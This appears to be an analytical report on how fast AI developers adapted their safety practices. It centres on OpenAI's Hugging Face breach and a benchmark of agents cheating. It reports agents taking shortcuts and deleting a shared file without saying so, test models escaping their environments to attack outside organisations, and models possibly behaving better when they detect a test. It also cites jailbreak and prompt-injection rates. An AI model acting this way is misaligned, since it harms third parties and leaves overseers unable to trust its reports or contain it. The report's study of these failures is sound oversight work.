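The gap between the top three and the rest is large and appears in both editions. Small score changes mean much less. For example, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use in 2026, which may explain part of xAI's fall. Reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms largely because people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, a serious failure that has little to do with reasoning models.

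Some of the indicators reward agreement with the institute, giving companies credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Someone who opposes such a ban could reasonably exclude the endorsement indicator. When the December edition appeared, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advanced, while xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

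The index's more basic limit is that it relies on what companies disclose. In the July edition, OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its broad testing and use of outside testers. Days later, its models broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. The reviewers had spotted part of the weakness when they pointed out that the period of internal use was largely unassessed, since OpenAI had told them that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". They could not have known about the message board that OpenAI's staff had first seen in May.

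In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford-led researchers score 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including training data, computing power and how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but cautions that the questions had changed and become more demanding.

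DeepSeek does much better here than on the Safety Index, scoring only three points below OpenAI even though it did not submit a report. The researchers scored DeepSeek on R1, which has a detailed training paper, and OpenAI on o3, whose training OpenAI has kept mostly secret. IBM, which doesn't compete at the frontier, came first with 95 points. Being open about how a model was built helps other researchers, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the model for dangerous behaviour.

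For agents, the closest match is the AI Agent Index, whose 2025 edition Leon Staufer, Stephen Casper and others published in February 2026. The index records what developers disclose about 30 agents but gives no overall grades. It lists no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents that could work with a high degree of independence, developers had published safety tests of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The three leading developers made all four, but most companies that sell agents build them on another company's model, and many seem to rely on that model's card.

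### How often the models cheat

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the jailbreaking contest for o3-mini, tests the models themselves. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public tracker that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. The benchmark runs an agent several times through each of 25 scenarios, which combine ordinary tasks with a tempting shortcut, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

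| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The worst came from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese company Moonshot, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports.

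The order of the top models is uncertain. Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and with 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in two and never in the others scores 8%. So the gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could come from a couple of scenarios. A rate above 50% is too high to come from so few.

Google made both a fairly honest model and the worst one in the test. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and a weaker model may cheat because it can't do the task properly. Gemini 3.8 is also an older generation. Training tasks that reward cheating probably contribute too, and a company can remove them between models, as Anthropic did with some of its computer-use tasks. Anthropic's rate in Gray Swan's test fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, although nobody has shown that removing those tasks caused the drop.

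Developers rank differently depending on the risk. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and files, while attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. But in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons worked more often on Google's Gemini 4 Neon (6.2% of the time) than on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (2.9%).

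Definitions of cheating also differ, so a company could do well by one and badly by another without changing anything. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its totals as minimums because its automatic monitor misses some cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also counts skipped checks and answers guessed from clues near the task.

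A model's score is an even less reliable measure of its maker's safety process. OpenAI produced both the model that cheats least and the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, four months apart. Gray Swan can test only what a company releases, so it learns nothing about what happens during training, how quickly staff respond to an alert or whether anyone would have stopped a bad release. A low rate may also partly reflect the model recognising that it is being tested, as peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 suggested.

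Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the committee that oversees safety there. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the results, and Gray Swan publishes the full data. Still, the tracker's first ranking put four OpenAI models at the top, so a second group with no ties to any developer should repeat the test.

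## Why some developers adapted faster

OpenAI published a system card for o1-preview the day it released the model, but took almost two years to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which its most capable models use tools. Any explanation of why some companies adapted faster than others also has to account for such differences within a single company.

### Rules and teams already in place

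A scaling policy can help a company adapt faster by deciding in advance which safeguards a release requires. Classifiers that block questions about weapons need work from researchers, product engineers and staff who handle customer complaints, most of whom have other priorities. If a published policy requires the classifiers before the next release, safety staff don't have to persuade each department separately. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function" and credits it with the classifiers it built for ASL-3.

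If Anthropic is right, companies with early policies and testing teams should have changed first, and changed most where their rules set a clear target. The evidence fits the first prediction fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had policies before o1-preview came out and were the first three to publish rules for misaligned models. Meta had tested a model as a hacking agent by then but had no scaling policy, and it took much longer.

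OpenAI fits the second prediction only in part. By December 2024 it had a framework, a panel to judge catastrophic risks and a monitor for the chain of thought, but in the summer of 2026 it ran its most dangerous hacking tests with the monitors off. One answer is that staff only have to do what the rules specify, and OpenAI's framework, which focused on protections before a release, didn't clearly require them to monitor tests of a prototype that the company never meant to release. That is probably true, but it makes the explanation less useful, because it leaves open why OpenAI hadn't written such a rule.

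Some of the effect attributed to the rules may also come from the people who wrote them. Leaders who worry about catastrophes are likely to adopt strict policies and to pay for strong protections, and they might have paid for the protections without the policies. Anthropic provided a rough test of this in February 2026, when it replaced some of its binding requirements with public goals. If the binding rules were the only reason it held back products, it should have become less willing to do so after the change. But nine months later it paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. This is only one case, and public goals may exert some pressure too, but it suggests that the leaders' own concern matters as well as the rules.

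### Release pressure

Safety testing takes time just before a launch, when a delay hurts a company most. A company in a hurry is therefore likely to add protections faster if they don't hold up a release.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to safety-test its latest models. For GPT-4, OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts seven months before launch. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests are faster, but testers still need time to learn how a new model behaves. METR usually needs at least a week or two.

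The New York Times reported a more serious case on 29 September 2026. According to the story, which Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further protections.

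凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. Pusateri said the company takes all security reports and concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Pusateri added that OpenAI was improving its practices as models became more capable but recognised that it needed to move faster.

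This is unusually direct evidence, because the executives gave the schedule as their reason before anybody knew the test results, and the Times saw the emails. But a few emails don't show everything the executives considered. A monitor runs alongside a test and needn't delay it, although somebody has to connect it to the test environment and find the computing power for it. When the executives said "We have to release on time", they may have meant that monitoring was a lower priority than other work.

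Release pressure helps explain why the industry as a whole left slow, unglamorous work undone, but it explains differences between companies much less well, because they all face it. It doesn't explain why Anthropic did more of that work than xAI. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relays an Axios report from November in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety. Meta released its first major reasoning model 19 months after o1-preview, so it had more time to prepare than anyone, though it was also under pressure to catch up. It was still late to adopt rules on loss of control.

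### Before and after the breach

A serious accident can quickly change a company's priorities. If accidents drive adaptation, a burst of changes should follow soon after one, mostly at the company responsible, and those changes should address what went wrong. OpenAI's record in 2026 closely fits this pattern.

| | January to mid-July 2026 | 21 July to the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Many large training runs and most staff use of coding agents | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
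| Pauses | Access to one long-running model | Work in research clusters; two weeks of reinforcement learning; all work with Astra that fell short of new security rules; training again after the September escape |
| Reporting of misbehaviour | No published rules | Published rules and six incident reports |
| Outside investigation | Tests of models before release | METR and Redwood Research examined internal records of the breach |
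| Published plans | A document on legal requirements | A four-part plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response; a proposal for safety cases during training |

The four-part plan comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory 705 days after it released o1-preview and 28 days after it disclosed its part in the breach. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the company has since moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety. In the interview, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the hacks came from a few models tested under the same flawed procedures, which the company had dropped.

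This comparison is better evidence than any between companies, because so much else stayed the same. In August OpenAI had the same framework and competitors as in June, and was still preparing a major launch.

*OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI representatives said the measures of 18 August were not a direct response to the breach, and attributed them partly to Astra's hacking abilities and the general pace of progress. This explanation is plausible in part, because OpenAI had concluded on 6 August that Astra might be Critical, which alone would have been a reason to tighten the security around it. But it doesn't explain so well why OpenAI extended compulsory monitoring to models no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released and which had taken part in the breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,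 also said that the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The harder problem for this explanation is that OpenAI had several warnings between late May and early July and did little about them, although each should have shown that the test environment didn't work. The obvious difference in late July was that Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the FBI, so OpenAI could no longer treat it as an internal matter.

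Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, run dangerous operations for years with few accidents. Safety researchers have found that these organisations treat small anomalies as signs of a larger fault and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that organisations using AI in high-risk settings need the same habits.

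By that standard OpenAI did badly in June. It also reacted defensively in July, when researchers at the security company Hacktron said they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into its systems. OpenAI first questioned their methods, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, disparaged their efforts in a shared Slack channel. Stuckey later apologised and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, 凤凰网 reports. Still, ignored warnings are easy to find after an accident. Without knowing how many similar alerts other developers ignored without consequences, nobody can say that OpenAI's habits were worse.

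Other companies seem to have learned something from OpenAI's accident. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests. This is some evidence that one company's failure prompts others to check their own records, but not that they change their procedures as much as the company that had the accident.

### Who pays and who decides

Some safety work requires computing power, information and permission from several teams. A safety team can add a chapter to a system card mostly by itself, but to monitor every training run, it needs part of the computing budget, access to the research clusters and the authority to interrupt other people's work. If these requirements affect how quickly developers adapt, system cards should change first and training last.

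OpenAI fits this pattern, because it published its system card first, then revised its policy, and then made monitoring compulsory. Monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it covers. But OpenAI found that computing within weeks of the breach, so it could presumably have found it earlier. It put other uses first in the spring because monitoring needs so much computing, and it changed its mind because of the breach.

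Divided responsibility probably did more damage than cost did. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* describes teams that saw the agents' activity in late May and failed to raise the alarm. According to employees quoted by the Times, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and Altman was not deeply involved. The people who saw the message board were therefore not the people who could stop the tests, and no procedure reliably connected the two groups. The later rule that a serious alert must reach the safety, security and research teams together looks like a direct attempt to fix this problem.

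People also take knowledge with them when they move. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is a machine-written summary of a news report, so it is weak evidence about why OpenAI did this or how well the new arrangement works.

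OpenAI reorganised after the breach, so the reorganisation can't explain its slowness in the spring. Some safety work continued afterwards. OpenAI announced its broadest monitoring rules within days of the report and rated Astra Critical two weeks after that. Spreading safety staff among the teams that run the models might have helped with the problem in May, when the wrong people had the information. The danger is that nobody in those teams has safety as their main job, so they will again give it lower priority when a launch approaches.

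The loss of three safety researchers in early October is better documented. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals followed a thorough investigation.

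Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe a problem that exists either way. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say OpenAI was still making up its policies on working with outside investigators during the investigation, and they ask the company to set out clearly what employees may do. Staff who don't know what they can safely tell METR will probably tell it less.

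The dismissals also removed people from the projects OpenAI was relying on to improve. Wang had helped lead the safety case programme, and left within about a week of OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training. Korbak had worked on the cause of Astra's loss of monitorability. OpenAI still published its findings about monitorability in November, but the dismissals may have made that work slower or less thorough.

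### What laws and governments changed

A law sets the same deadline and minimum requirements for every company it covers. If laws drove the changes, we would expect developers to have published what the law requires at about the time it took effect, and those furthest behind to have changed their processes the most.

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers meet duties that began on 2 August. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act was not due to take effect until 2027, so it can explain little of what has happened so far.

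Laws can't explain why the leading companies first wrote scaling policies, because the policies came before the laws. Anthropic says the principles behind these voluntary policies helped inform all three measures. The law then made some of the companies' practices compulsory for others.

The laws still had some effect on the leading developers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the European and Californian requirements. The document also restored harmful manipulation to the dangers that the company's rules cover. But OpenAI kept the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Governance Framework barely covered models that only staff use. That gap already mattered, because in late May OpenAI's staff saw agents in an internal test reach the internet without permission.

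The evidence that regulation had an effect is stronger for the companies that were behind. xAI agreed in July 2025 to sign the European code's chapter on safety and security, and it published its final risk policy on 20 August, 18 days after the legal duties began. Meta refused to sign the code, but it added rules on loss of control to its framework sometime between December 2025 and June 2026, around the time California's law took effect. Both companies had other reasons to act. For instance, researchers at rival companies were publicly criticising xAI over Grok 4, and xAI had already published a draft policy in February. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which answer mainly to Chinese regulators, had still published no safety framework by mid-2026.

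A government can also act directly, which is faster. According to Axios, Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 of what Claude Mythos could do led the Trump administration to become the industry's gatekeeper. In June an executive order called for voluntary government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

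Government pressure can speed up even a leading developer. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market in under three weeks, with a new filter against the jailbreak that had prompted the government's controls. But the pressure applied only to products that customers could use. On the day Fable 5 came back, OpenAI's agents were still using their improvised message board inside a test that no regulator was monitoring.

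CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details about the breach, and that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena shortly before the company published its technical report. The letter and subpoena may have affected how much OpenAI disclosed, but they didn't cause it to write the report, which it had promised in July.

The laws did more to bring slower companies up to a minimum standard than to speed up the leaders, and they mostly affected what companies publish. That could change if regulators start to ask about training and internal use.

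### Outside evaluators and rivals' example

Outsiders can find problems that a company's staff have missed or would prefer not to discuss. Reviewers at *Nature* got DeepSeek to publish safety tests of R1, and outside evaluators caught Mythos 5 attacking real organisations, which Anthropic's own tests had missed. DeepSeek was one of the slowest developers to adapt and Anthropic one of the fastest, so outside evaluation seems to help both kinds of company. But it only works if the company gives outsiders access, and companies that do may already be more willing to change.

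Developers can improve their safety processes by following a rival's example. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within eight months. On 12 September 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which NPR reports was a response to concerns about safety. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a commitment to ongoing access like an employee's, but they worry that OpenAI might abandon it.

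Competition can also discourage safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and open-weight models make such a release more likely. According to Axios, American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down unilaterally would let China take the lead, where open-weight models are catching up. Open weights weaken the argument for some protections, but they don't force a company to drop them. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards four months after DeepSeek published R1's weights.

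*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signatories soon rose from 1,171 to 1,324, by Willison's account, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

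Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version, two companies each decide whether to slow down. The table gives illustrative values for what one company gains.

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gets one more point by continuing than by slowing down. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

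In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in the second half of 2026. The simple game leaves out losses from accidents. If continuing without better protections brings an expected loss of 2 points from breaches, lawsuits and lost trust, the payoffs in the bottom row fall to 2 and −1, and slowing down becomes the better choice in both columns. OpenAI's breach may have changed its estimate of those losses. A company also gives up much less with a short pause than with a long one. The letter's argument is therefore more convincing for a slowdown of many months than for basic precautions such as monitoring a test, which a company can take without waiting for anyone.

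A company can also use competition as an excuse. OpenAI supported the letter, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future", which committed the company to nothing at the time. Still, the letter is hard to dismiss as public relations, because many of the people who signed it would lose money or influence from a slowdown.

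Agreeing to slow down together carries a legal risk. On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of other subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed that day. They also cite the July letter as an earlier sign of coordination.

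According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The dispute is over whether four public statements amount to an agreement, and rivals saying similar things on the same day doesn't prove that they made one. Amodei's essay had acknowledged the antitrust problem and suggested that the government should mediate talks between companies, or at least make them possible.

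The suit came too late to explain why some developers were slow to adapt before September 2026. It could matter from now on if lawyers advise companies not to discuss safety with their rivals. A company could still publish its methods or copy a competitor's, but companies would find it harder to jointly promise not to build models with unreadable reasoning, the kind of agreement Balesni was working on at OpenAI.

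### How much the comparison can establish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had early policies, experienced testers, outside evaluators and a lot of public attention, while most of the slower developers lacked several of these. Because there are about as many possible explanations as companies, comparing the two groups can't show which advantage mattered most, or whether all of them came from something else, such as founders who took catastrophic risks seriously from the start.

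Following one company over time avoids part of this problem, but in the summer of 2026 too much happened at once to separate the causes. In the four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, its staff signed the letter, it concluded that Astra might be Critical, and state officials began to demand answers. The breach probably started most of this, though not Astra's abilities. We can only guess how much OpenAI would have done without the publicity.

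Public documents are also a poor record of what companies do. OpenAI's framework contained rules about internal use for more than a year while, according to the employees, executives were turning down requests for better monitoring. Outsiders know this because a serious breach led to official reports, independent investigations and leaks. They know much less about Google DeepMind, xAI or DeepSeek, which have not had to explain themselves in as much detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the Times that OpenAI's security measures seemed very poor but that other AI companies were not much better. If so, some of the apparent differences between developers reflect how closely outsiders have examined each one.

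Investigators could learn more from records showing when staff first asked for a protection, what it would have cost and who turned it down, but companies rarely publish them. METR and Redwood Research saw some of OpenAI's internal records after the breach. Nobody has comparable records from a developer that received the same kind of warning and acted on it in time.
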